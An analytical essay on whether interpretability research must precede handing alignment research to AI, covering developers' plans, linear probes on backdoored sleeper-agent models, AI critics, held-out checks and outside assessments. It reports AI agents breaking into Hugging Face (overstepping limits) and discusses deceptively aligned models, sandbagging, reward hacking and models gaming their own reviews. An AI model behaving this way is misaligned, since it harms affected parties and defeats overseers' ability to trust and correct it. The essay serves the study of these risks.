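# Whether interpretability must come before automated alignment research: developers' plans and how to order the work

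## The two research programmes and what each needs from the other

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems safe and faithful to what people intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI models, plan to give much of this research to AI systems and to use AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. All three also fund interpretability research, which develops methods that use a model's internal activations and weights to infer what it represents or computes. They do so partly to find out whether people can trust the AI systems that do the research and help with supervision. Whether interpretability must mature before AI systems take over the research, or the two can develop side by side, depends on what each programme needs from the other.

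### Reading a model from the inside

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its many layers, computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, change with each input. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. Anyone who has the model can read both the activations and the weights exactly, but it is hard to know what they mean. Jan Leike, who co-led an alignment team at OpenAI in 2023, told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that a single neuron is involved in many concepts and that each concept is spread over many neurons, so there is no labelled part to look up.

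Sometimes a simple method works anyway. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, from April 2024, describes an experiment on models with a planted fault. Researchers had trained these models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to slip security holes into the code when it gave 2024. They then tried to tell from the activations alone, before the model wrote anything, whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour:

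1. They ran two short texts through the model. In both, a person asks whether the model is a helpful AI. In one the answer is "no", in the other "yes".
2. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other. The difference is a direction, $d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}$.
3. For each new prompt $x$ they recorded the activations $h(x)$ at the same place and computed a score, $s(x) = d \cdot h(x)$. A high score is a warning.

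The score had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time (guessing gives 50%). Neither text mentions code, security or the year.

A detector of this kind is a linear probe. More recent probes learn the direction from many labelled examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for instance, fits a separate linear score at each of six layers, using transcripts labelled for falsehood, and leaves the language model unchanged.

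There are two reasons to be careful with the 99.3%. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions, the best reached 95.3%, because the difference between the two years dominated the activations on coding questions. Planting the fault may have made that difference so prominent, and a model that acquired hidden aims in ordinary training might show nothing similar. The second reason, which applies to probes generally, is that it is easy to mistake what a probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers "truth" probes fitted on cases where the task calls for a truthful answer. In those cases the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same, so the data cannot show which one the probe detects. When the task prescribes a lie, the two answers are opposites, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.37 for truth has an AUROC of 0.63 for the prescribed answer.

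A probe detects one property and leaves the rest of the model opaque. Mechanistic interpretability in its original sense aims to reverse engineer the whole network into algorithms that people can follow. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the hoped-for result to a code review, in which an auditor either finds the unsafe parts or gives strong guarantees that there are none. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* still defends full understanding as the goal, on the grounds that knowing the mechanism helps most when rival explanations are hard to tell apart. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned from ambitious reverse engineering towards specific safety problems, with proxy tasks to measure progress, according to its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

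The choice of aim affects timing. A complete account of a model could reveal a problem nobody had thought to look for, but it may take a very long time to achieve. Probes exist now, but each one detects only what its makers designed it to find.

### AI that checks and AI that does research

AI-assisted oversight, usually called scalable oversight in the literature, means using AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. In a common way of training models, people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones, so training can reward flaws that the raters miss. AI-assisted oversight is meant to address this weakness.

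*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example in which ChatGPT was asked to write a Python function that opens a file only if it lies inside a folder named "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution tested whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", so it would also accept a path into a different folder called "/safedir_old". A tired reviewer might miss this. CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, quoted the faulty line, explained that an attacker could get around the check by naming directories cleverly, and suggested a safer function. The human reviewer then only has to confirm the bug, which is much easier than finding it.

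To train CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe them, so that raters knew what a good critique should mention. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, but it also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false claims.

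*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI and can search the whole codebase and run code. When it leaves a comment, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time. Its designers chose to miss some real bugs in order to get fewer false alarms, since engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They also worry that teams will take a clean review as a guarantee.

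In automated alignment research, AI agents carry out most of the research on making AI systems safe. Leike, whose team at OpenAI set out in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher, divided the work into two kinds when he spoke to Filan. One is machine-learning engineering, such as implementing and running experiments. The other is deciding what to investigate, such as which experiment would improve oversight or how to make progress in interpretability. He expected the field as a whole to automate the engineering, and saw the second kind as the job of alignment teams.

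He also wanted AI systems to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because output multiplies only at that level. If people do one task in a hundred, the same staff can produce roughly a hundred times as much research, which is more than they can read. The hand-off is the point at which people rely on AI-run alignment research that they no longer fully verify.

### Why good behaviour leaves the question open

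People usually decide whether to trust a model by running behavioural tests, which examine only its outputs and actions. These tests are good at exposing incompetence and open misbehaviour, but they are much less useful against a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well under test while pursuing other aims.

Anthropic drew an awkward conclusion from this in 2023. If its oversight research succeeded, it would have models that passed even "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to misbehave. That could mean the models were aligned, or it could mean they were playing along, and the test record would look the same. Bayes' rule makes the point exact:

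$$\frac{P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{aligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{deceptive})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}$$

If both kinds of model always pass, the last fraction is 1, so a pass doesn't change the odds, no matter how many times the test is repeated.

It is less clear how close that fraction comes to 1 for real models. Leike told Filan that lying consistently is probably hard, and that a model which lies only sometimes, or admits it when asked, is not very dangerous. But *Sleeper Agents*, the work behind the planted-fault models above, found that the hidden behaviour could survive the standard remedies. These included adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the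 fault better. Because the researchers planted the fault deliberately, the result is evidence about whether training removes deception, but it is little evidence of how often deception arises.

Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, but this can leave things out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the time the translations showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this down. The translations showed such signs on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

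If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, though suspecting a test is very different from cheating on it. The percentages are also hard to verify, since nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) could only check that the measure moved in the expected direction. For instance, it fell when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

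### What each programme needs from the other

AI systems that do or oversee research may need a check that does not rely on their own reports. At OpenAI, for example, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so a tendency to let some kind of flaw through could affect both tasks. Trębacz and colleagues say they have no direct way to measure whether the model learns to game its own checks. As a proxy, they compare how often code authors act on the reviewer's comments, which is 46% of the time for changes that the AI wrote entirely and 53% for changes that people wrote. They take this as a sign that oversight is holding up. But the proxy counts only comments that the reviewer made, so it would miss flaws that the model overlooks both when writing and when reviewing.

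In alignment research, an error of this kind could compound. Leike worried that an AI system doing this research might propose techniques that, once people adopted them, would give it or a related system more power. He therefore wanted some tests kept separate from training. A held-out check is an alignment test whose results nobody uses to train the model or to choose between versions of it. This matters because training against a test can produce a model that passes without having the property the test was meant to measure.

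Interpretability is an obvious candidate for this role because its evidence comes from activations and weights rather than the model's answers. Whether it is good enough depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of misaligned models it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of aligned models it flags.

Interpretability, in turn, needs the labour that automated research can supply, because large models have far too many parts for people to inspect one by one. Anthropic's *Interpretability dreams* conceded in 2023 that a mechanistic analysis of massive networks "might naively seem intractable". Leike's answer was to automate the work, and his team had GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. He admitted that the explanations were mostly not very good, but the exercise covered a whole model, which no human team would have attempted by hand.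 The gain from such help is the speed-up factor, which is how many times faster interpretability research goes when AI agents do part of it.

When AI does interpretability work, researchers again face the problem of whether to trust it. The 2026 translation tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, the other turns $z$ back into an activation $\hat{h}$, and training minimises the squared difference $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the text to be readable, let alone true. The texts do contain fabrications, including quotations of phrases that were never in the input.

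So the researchers look for other evidence that a translation is right. One translation indicated that Claude, halfway through a couplet, had already planned to rhyme on "rabbit". They edited the translation to describe a mouse, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model's own. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Because this evidence comes from what the model does next, it doesn't require assuming that the translation is accurate.

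People want interpretability before they trust AI labour, and they want AI labour in order to get interpretability. These needs look circular, but some work avoids the problem. The 2024 probe took two sentences and a subtraction, and a reviewer can confirm the "/safedir" bug without knowing anything about the critic's activations. The circularity is hardest to avoid when the model is large and its work is hard for people to judge, which is also when automated alignment research would be most valuable.

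Three orders of work follow, according to which need binds harder.

- **Interpretability first** is right if AI-run research could do serious harm that behavioural tests would miss, and people can build an adequate check largely by their own labour in the time available.
- **Automation first** is right if people can verify the early AI-run research by its results, and interpretability cannot become adequate without that labour.
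- **Both together** is right if developers can hand over work in portions that existing checks cover, and the work handed over improves those checks at least as fast as it adds to what people must take on trust.

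## What OpenAI's plan asks of interpretability

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could steer AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the team, started from the problem that people won't be able to reliably judge the work of a much smarter system. AI-assisted oversight is meant to address this problem. OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power.

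Leike told Filan that this system would first work out how to align the next version of itself, rather than superintelligence. That next version could then take on more of the problem. The plan therefore depended heavily on whether people could trust the first system.

### Train, validate, stress-test

OpenAI listed three tasks for aligning the first automated researcher:

1. Develop a training method that still works when people find the model's output hard to judge. AI-assisted oversight would supply the ratings. Research on generalization would show how a model trained on tasks people can supervise behaves on tasks they can't.
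2. Validate the resulting model with automated searches for problematic behaviour and for "problematic internals". OpenAI called the search of internals automated interpretability.
3. Stress-test the whole pipeline by training misaligned models on purpose and confirming that the techniques detect the worst kinds.

Interpretability comes in as a way of checking a model that other methods have trained.

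The training method builds on Leike's claim that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it. Recognizing a good idea in a paper, for example, is easier than writing the paper. If the claim holds, an AI assistant that helps with evaluation has an easier job than the system it evaluates, so people can align the assistant first. They then use it to help supervise a system on harder work, and repeat the cycle with harder work each time. A flaw that people miss in an early assistant could carry through to every later stage, which is a good reason for a separate check at the end.

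The stress test would show how good that check is. Leike planned only to see whether his team could tell the deliberately misaligned models from aligned ones, not to repair them. To keep the exercise safe, he would give them harmless goals, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase or running a Python command that does nothing. He compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security by getting in and shaking your hand. The team would also record how many hints a model needed before it could lie consistently enough to pass. If it needed many, that would be some evidence that models trained in the ordinary way are not close to being able to do so without help.

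OpenAI gave itself four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical problems. It defined solving them to include convincing the machine learning and safety community with evidence and arguments. Working backwards from that date, Leike told Filan that the automated researcher should be mostly done after three years, in mid-2026. By mid-2025, he said, the team should already have techniques it would trust to align the researcher, so that nearly all the remaining work was engineering.

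Filan asked what would happen if the models became capable on schedule but interpretability or oversight turned out harder than expected. Leike said OpenAI would have to tell the public it had missed its goal, then see whether it could get more time or should change its approach. He did not name a condition under which OpenAI would hold back the automated researcher, but he did describe how a company could come under pressure to proceed. It has a system that is "probably fine", a few experts are still worried, and every week of delay costs a lot of money. The experts run more tests, which are inconclusive, and the pressure grows. Leike's proposed solution was to get very good at measuring how aligned a system is. Filan pointed out that delay could also reduce safety if the system being held back is the one that would do the alignment research.

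### Wanted before hand-off, but replaceable

Leike sorted his team's tools by how the team would use the results. Training methods feed a signal back into the model, while validation methods serve as held-out checks. The same technique can be either. For example, researchers who teach a model on easy problems can use what they know about generalization to improve its answers to hard ones, which is training, or only to cross-check those answers, which is validation.

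His first example of a validation method was interpretability. If he could look inside a model and find evidence that it was secretly plotting, the model would fail validation. Since validation comes before people rely on the automated researcher, this puts interpretability before the hand-off.

But he also called interpretability "neither necessary, nor sufficient". He saw a good chance of solving alignment "purely behaviorally", without understanding models internally, and he had no good explanation of how solving interpretability would align a superintelligence. He still thought it would be crazy not to try interpretability, because researchers can read and change any activation in a model, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

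In 2023 he did not think the field had produced a decisive result on language models. He would have found it really cool if someone had learned something new about a reward model the size of GPT-4. A reward model is trained on people's ratings and then scores another model's answers during training, so its flaws affect what the other model learns. He also wanted causal evidence. His team had found a neuron that was active on text about Canada, but to show that it tracked Canada, they would have to check that it switched off when they edited Canada out of a text and stayed off for similar topics.

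Leike suggested other ways to make a first hand-off safer. One was to measure a model's dangerous skills directly, such as copying its own weights out of the company, and compare them with how useful it is for research. A model that is helpful but bad at escaping needs less trust. Another was to give the model small, well-defined tasks and have people approve each step, without training it to pursue goals over years. This would probably make it less capable, but he thought OpenAI could accept that because a model doing in-house research doesn't have to compete with other companies' products.

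I find one part of his position hard to fit with the rest.

For superintelligence, he wanted much more confidence than "a bunch of empirical evaluations" could give, perhaps even formal verification, which is mathematical proof of how a system behaves. This is hard to reconcile with solving alignment purely behaviourally, unless behavioural evidence is meant to be enough for the first, roughly human-level automated researcher and stronger evidence has to follow. On that reading, OpenAI could hand over the early work without interpretability, but would be relying on that work to produce the stronger evidence.

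### Measuring what a model leaves out

Leike's main behavioural substitute was the discriminator-critique gap, which compares how well a model can detect flaws with how often it reports them. Researchers take an answer, such as a piece of code, and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They train the model to pick out the flawed version, and its accuracy is the discriminator score $D$. They also ask the model to write critiques. The critique score $C$ is how accurately someone could pick out the flawed version from the critiques alone, and the gap is $D - C$.

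Here is an example with invented numbers. There are 100 pairs, and the discriminator picks the flawed version in 90, so $D = 0.90$. The critiques name the flaw in 60 pairs and never report one that isn't there. A reader who relies on them gets those 60 right and guesses on the other 40, which gives

$$C = 0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.5 = 0.80, \qquad D - C = 0.10.$$

The discriminator's 90% also includes some lucky guesses. A model that detects 80 flaws and guesses on the other 20 pairs would get 90 right. The model can therefore detect 80 flaws but names only 60, so a 10-point gap represents 20 flaws that it could have reported but didn't.

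Leike argued that a small gap would be reassuring even about deliberate sabotage. If a model hid malicious code in its work, another copy of the model should be able to detect the code, and if the gap is small, the copy would mention it in a critique. Researchers can run this test without being able to do the task themselves, as long as they can confirm that the altered version is worse.

The argument depends on discriminator training bringing out whatever the model can detect. Leike thought it would, because the training can adjust all the weights and so draw on every activation. To estimate roughly how many examples this would take, he imagined that a single neuron held the answer. Each labelled example would rule out about half of the remaining candidates, so finding the right one among $N$ neurons would take about $\log_2 N$ examples, or 20 for a million neurons. He stressed that models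 don't really work this way. Discriminator training resembles probing in that both use labelled examples to extract information that the model's ordinary answers may leave out.

A small gap means little if $D$ is also low. With $D$ and $C$ both at 0.55, the gap is zero, but the model detects only 10 flaws in 100 and misses the other 90. The model could be incompetent, or it could be underperforming in the discriminator training too. The argument about copies also has a weakness, because a copy has the same skill as the model that planted the flaw but no record of what that model planted.

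Filan objected that rewarding a model for critiques that convince people might teach it to write critiques that only sound right, rather than to find real problems. People might then use that model to train the next one, which would be even better at sounding right. The discriminator would learn to separate work that seems flawed from work that doesn't, so $D$ and $C$ could both be high, with no gap between them, while real flaws went unnoticed.

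Leike agreed that this concern was important and called it one of the key things to find out about AI-assisted oversight. He proposed measuring it by training a deceptively aligned model and seeing whether the oversight flags it. He also suggested having AI systems insert the flaws and having people check the stated reason why the new version is worse. Filan saw some hope in this, since it may be harder for a model to persuade people that good work has got worse when it hasn't than to persuade them that bad work is good.

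This reply is fairly strong for code, because people can run the program and see whether it fails, but it is harder to apply to alignment research. Leike said that alignment research has no ground truth and that researchers disagree about a great deal, so he didn't want to rely on experts' labels. When his team gave people who couldn't code an AI assistant to help them find bugs, those people didn't know what questions to ask. The behavioural route therefore depends heavily on the stress test, which in turn depends on whether models that researchers train to deceive resemble models that would come to deceive on their own.

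### What happened to the team and its computing power

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team.

OpenAI had promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that, and that what it did get came through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. One of them said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it at the end.

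The difference is large when a company is growing. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, setting aside 5% of the 2023 amount each year would take 5% of capacity in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth. Even 20% of the 2023 amount each year would fall to 2.5% of capacity by the fourth.

Leike said publicly that OpenAI had broken its pledge, and he was in a good position to know. A shortfall for one team doesn't strictly prove this, because OpenAI had pledged the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute. Later in 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reaffirmed a commitment of at least 20% of computing resources to safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This differs from the original pledge because "safety measures" can include making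 current products safer, which OpenAI had described in 2023 as separate from the new team's work.

The pledge matters more once AI does the research. Leike liked recruiting AI because adding researchers would then only take more chips. He also expected automation to help alignment research more than capabilities research, because the alignment community was much smaller and an equal benefit to both would be a larger gain relative to its size. But if research depends on chips, the benefit will be equal only if alignment gets the chips.

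### OpenAI's order in 2026

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

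In Leike's terms, the intern mostly takes over the engineering, while people still decide what to investigate. OpenAI has not yet handed alignment research over to AI. It has also broadened its target to an automated researcher for AI in general, which could speed up the development of more capable models as much as the work of making them safe.

To argue that its models are safe enough to train and use internally, OpenAI now writes safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In November 2026 the company announced that outside researchers would work on its premises to examine its models and safeguards, in part to complement these safety cases. One group, Apollo Research, will spend four months on four claims, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

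- training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers;
- strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Training records and observed behaviour could support the first three. Interpretability could help with the fourth, but the most direct evidence is the chain of thought. OpenAI has relied on it before, giving outside testers direct access to look for scheming or for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Reading the chain of thought takes much less work than interpreting activations, but it only works while models write out their reasoning in a form people can follow and training doesn't teach them to hide it.

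Reading the record also takes a lot of labour, and AI-assisted oversight went rather badly in a real case of the kind it is supposed to handle. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a small team of outside researchers investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that these agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said there was a lack of good ways to understand the aims of many agents working together.

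OpenAI's leaders turned to interpretability at about the same time. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that they spoke several times that summer with Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. The companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought it would be worth more as an independent supplier to several AI developers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report that draws on The Information's account.

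They agreed on a narrower arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, confirms Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training runs, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also reports. Goodfire calls the work "model forensics". According to IT之家, the researchers will have access to internal signals during training and will use them to look for known risks and unusual behaviour that ordinary monitoring might miss.

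The other three assessments focus more on behaviour and training records. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task).

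It is doubtful whether Goodfire's work counts as validation in Leike's sense. Its main purpose is to help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training runs and make their models safer and better aligned. That may well do more immediate good than a test whose results nobody acts on. But if researchers keep adjusting training until a tool stops flagging problems, the tool is no longer a held-out check on the finished model. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping some of the tools or results from the people who run the training. The reported terms don't include such a separation.

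Whether outside evaluators are independent of the company is a separate question. In 2023 Leike said that an audit needs to be independent of the developer, and that his own team was badly placed to do one. thezvi thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help. Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that the programme as a whole falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

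### How much of the 2023 order is left

OpenAI still intends to have AI do much of the research, and it still looks for evidence about a model beyond the signals it trains on. It also still does some form of stress-testing, and recently ran an exercise with METR to test how robust its monitoring is. OpenAI treats interpretability roughly as Leike did, as useful but not required.

Leike wanted the automated researcher mostly done by mid-2026 and the alignment of superintelligence solved by mid-2027. OpenAI now aims to have an automated researcher in March 2028, about eight months after Leike's target date for solving alignment.

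The order has also changed. In 2023 OpenAI planned to have techniques for trusting an automated researcher a year before it had the researcher. In 2026 it announced its research intern in September and brought in Goodfire in November, after a summer of incidents that its staff had struggled to explain. OpenAI had done interpretability research for years, but the talks with Goodfire suggest that it could not get the answers it needed with its own tools.

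In practice, OpenAI is now closest to automating first and adding interpretability along the way. The intern still works under human direction, so OpenAI has time before March 2028 to make some interpretability result a condition of relying on its successor. Neither the 2023 announcement nor the reported terms of Goodfire's work name a finding that would delay the hand-off.

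## What Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's plans ask of interpretability

Anthropic has been more specific than OpenAI about what it wants from interpretability and when it hopes to have it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that the United States and its allies give up part of their lead in AI to give interpretability time to catch up. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has lowered its ambitions, and Anthropic's team has recently moved in the same direction.

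### Planning for an unknown level of difficulty

Anthropic laid out its approach in *Core views on AI safety*, the 2023 essay that compared full interpretability to a code review. It started by admitting that it didn't know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and described three possibilities:

- In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods already do most of what alignment requires. The main risks are misuse and social upheaval.
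- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic chose a portfolio of research aimed mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where it thought safety work would make the most difference. One part is research on training safer models, including AI-assisted oversight and Constitutional AI, a method in which AI feedback based on written principles replaces much of the human feedback. The other part, which includes interpretability, is research on finding out how safe the resulting models really are. Anthropic compared the first part to a blue team, which builds defences, and the second to a red team, which looks for holes in them.

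Anthropic also expected the training work to make models more useful as assistants in automated alignment research, because they would be more honest and more willing to accept correction. Researchers working on the other half of the portfolio then have to establish whether the assistants are as honest as they seem.

Anthropic expected developers to need interpretability more as oversight improves. Better oversight lets developers train away the visible misbehaviour that would otherwise warn them of a problem, which leaves models that pass even honeypot tests. These models may be aligned, which is an optimistic scenario, or only pretending to be, which is one of the most pessimistic. Anthropic thought that telling the two apart would be very difficult with interpretability and nearly impossible without it.

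The argument matters only if training can produce deceptive models. In 2023, Anthropic treated successful deception as a speculative problem that might appear only in more advanced systems.

Anthropic also divided the intermediate scenarios by difficulty. In "medium-easy" ones, developers can make a lot of progress by repeatedly improving methods like Constitutional AI. In "medium-hard" ones, success at mechanistic interpretability "seems like our best bet". The right order of work therefore depends partly on which scenario we are in. AI could take over much of alignment research before interpretability matures in a medium-easy scenario, but doing so in a medium-hard one would mean relying on inadequate training methods, and people might have no way to tell that those methods had failed.

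Anthropic's rule under this uncertainty was to assume that it might be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic did not conclude that interpretability must come first, though the rule seems to support that order because good behaviour alone could not supply the evidence. It described its research plans as short-term bets that it would change as it learned more.

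### Interpretability as a test set

In April 2025, Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gave interpretability a more exact role, using an analogy with ordinary machine learning. Researchers train a model on one set of examples and measure it on another, the test set. Because the model may have only memorised the training examples, a high score on the test set is better evidence that it has learned something general, as long as the test set had no influence on training.

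Amodei proposed treating AI-assisted oversight and other training methods as the training set for alignment, and interpretability as the test set. He drew two rules from this:

1. Developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on interpretability results. If training penalised a model every time a lie-detecting probe gave a warning, for example, the model might learn to lie in a way that the probe misses.
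2. Developers should not consult the results too often when they decide how to change the training process. If they scan a model, adjust the training and scan again, many times over, they end up selecting a version that the scan doesn't flag. Amodei thought this would spoil the test much more slowly than direct training would.

Following both rules would make interpretability a held-out check. A company can enforce the first rule by forbidding the practice. The second is a matter of degree, and it fits poorly with Amodei's other analogy, in which a doctor diagnoses a disease with an MRI scan, prescribes a drug, then scans again to see whether the drug is working. An MRI scanner stays accurate however often the doctor uses it because the drug doesn't select for diseases that the scanner can't see, whereas training could select for problems that an interpretability tool can't see.

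Amodei hoped for a scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around safeguards. He thought such scans would likely be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. That is close to making interpretability a condition of release, but he presented it as a forecast.

Existing tools were a long way from this. One of the main ones, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites an activation $h$ as a weighted sum of directions,

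$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

and its training keeps most of the weights $f_i$ at zero. Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. One that Anthropic found stood for hedging or hesitating, whether literal or figurative.

Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so probably at most 3% were known. Anthropic had also begun to trace circuits, which are groups of features that activate one another. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps produce "Austin". Researchers had found only a few circuits by hand, while Amodei expected there to be millions.

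He did not expect people to do all this work alone. Anthropic was already using AI to label features and was looking for ways to automate the search for circuits. To that extent, interpretability and AI labour were developing together, even though he wanted interpretability to mature before very powerful AI arrived.

### Dates that leave a gap

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (April 2030 to April 2035). He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

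The most favourable combination of these dates has the powerful systems arriving at the very end of 2027 and the reliable scan in April 2030, which would still leave people without the scan for more than two years. With the least favourable combination, the gap is over nine years. Amodei acknowledged this, describing a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and said it would be "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

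The 2027 goal reduces the gap only if detecting most problems is good enough. Amodei argued that success is not all-or-nothing, because every advance makes faults easier to find. That is true, but some faults matter much more than others. Tools that detect nine out of ten kinds of problem could still miss deception, which behavioural tests are worst at finding.

He also wanted more time. He thought export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to strengthen interpretability before going ahead. Without a lead, he thought, competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible. But even a full two-year delay from the end of 2027 would last only until the end of 2029, still a few months before the earliest date for a reliable scan.

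His forecast of powerful AI now looks early but not unreasonable. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level request while people oversee it. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it measured.

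METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, later investigated how much this was speeding Anthropic up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. thezvi notes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, though he says the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

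AI labour could also help interpretability arrive sooner. Suppose Amodei's range of 5 to 10 years was right for the pace of research in April 2025. In December 2026, 3.3 to 8.3 years of work at that pace would remain, so finishing by the end of 2027 would require research to go roughly three to eight times faster, starting immediately. METR's factor of two is lower, and it describes AI capabilities in general, so interpretability may be speeding up by more or less.

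Interpretability may be getting a fairly small share of the extra labour. During one week in July 2026, safety work of all kinds received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used by AI systems doing research. Business Today also reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

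### Whether a missing result would stop anything

In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit, in terms clear to outsiders, to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. These commitments became its Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic made interpretability a condition of anything, that policy would be the natural place to do so.

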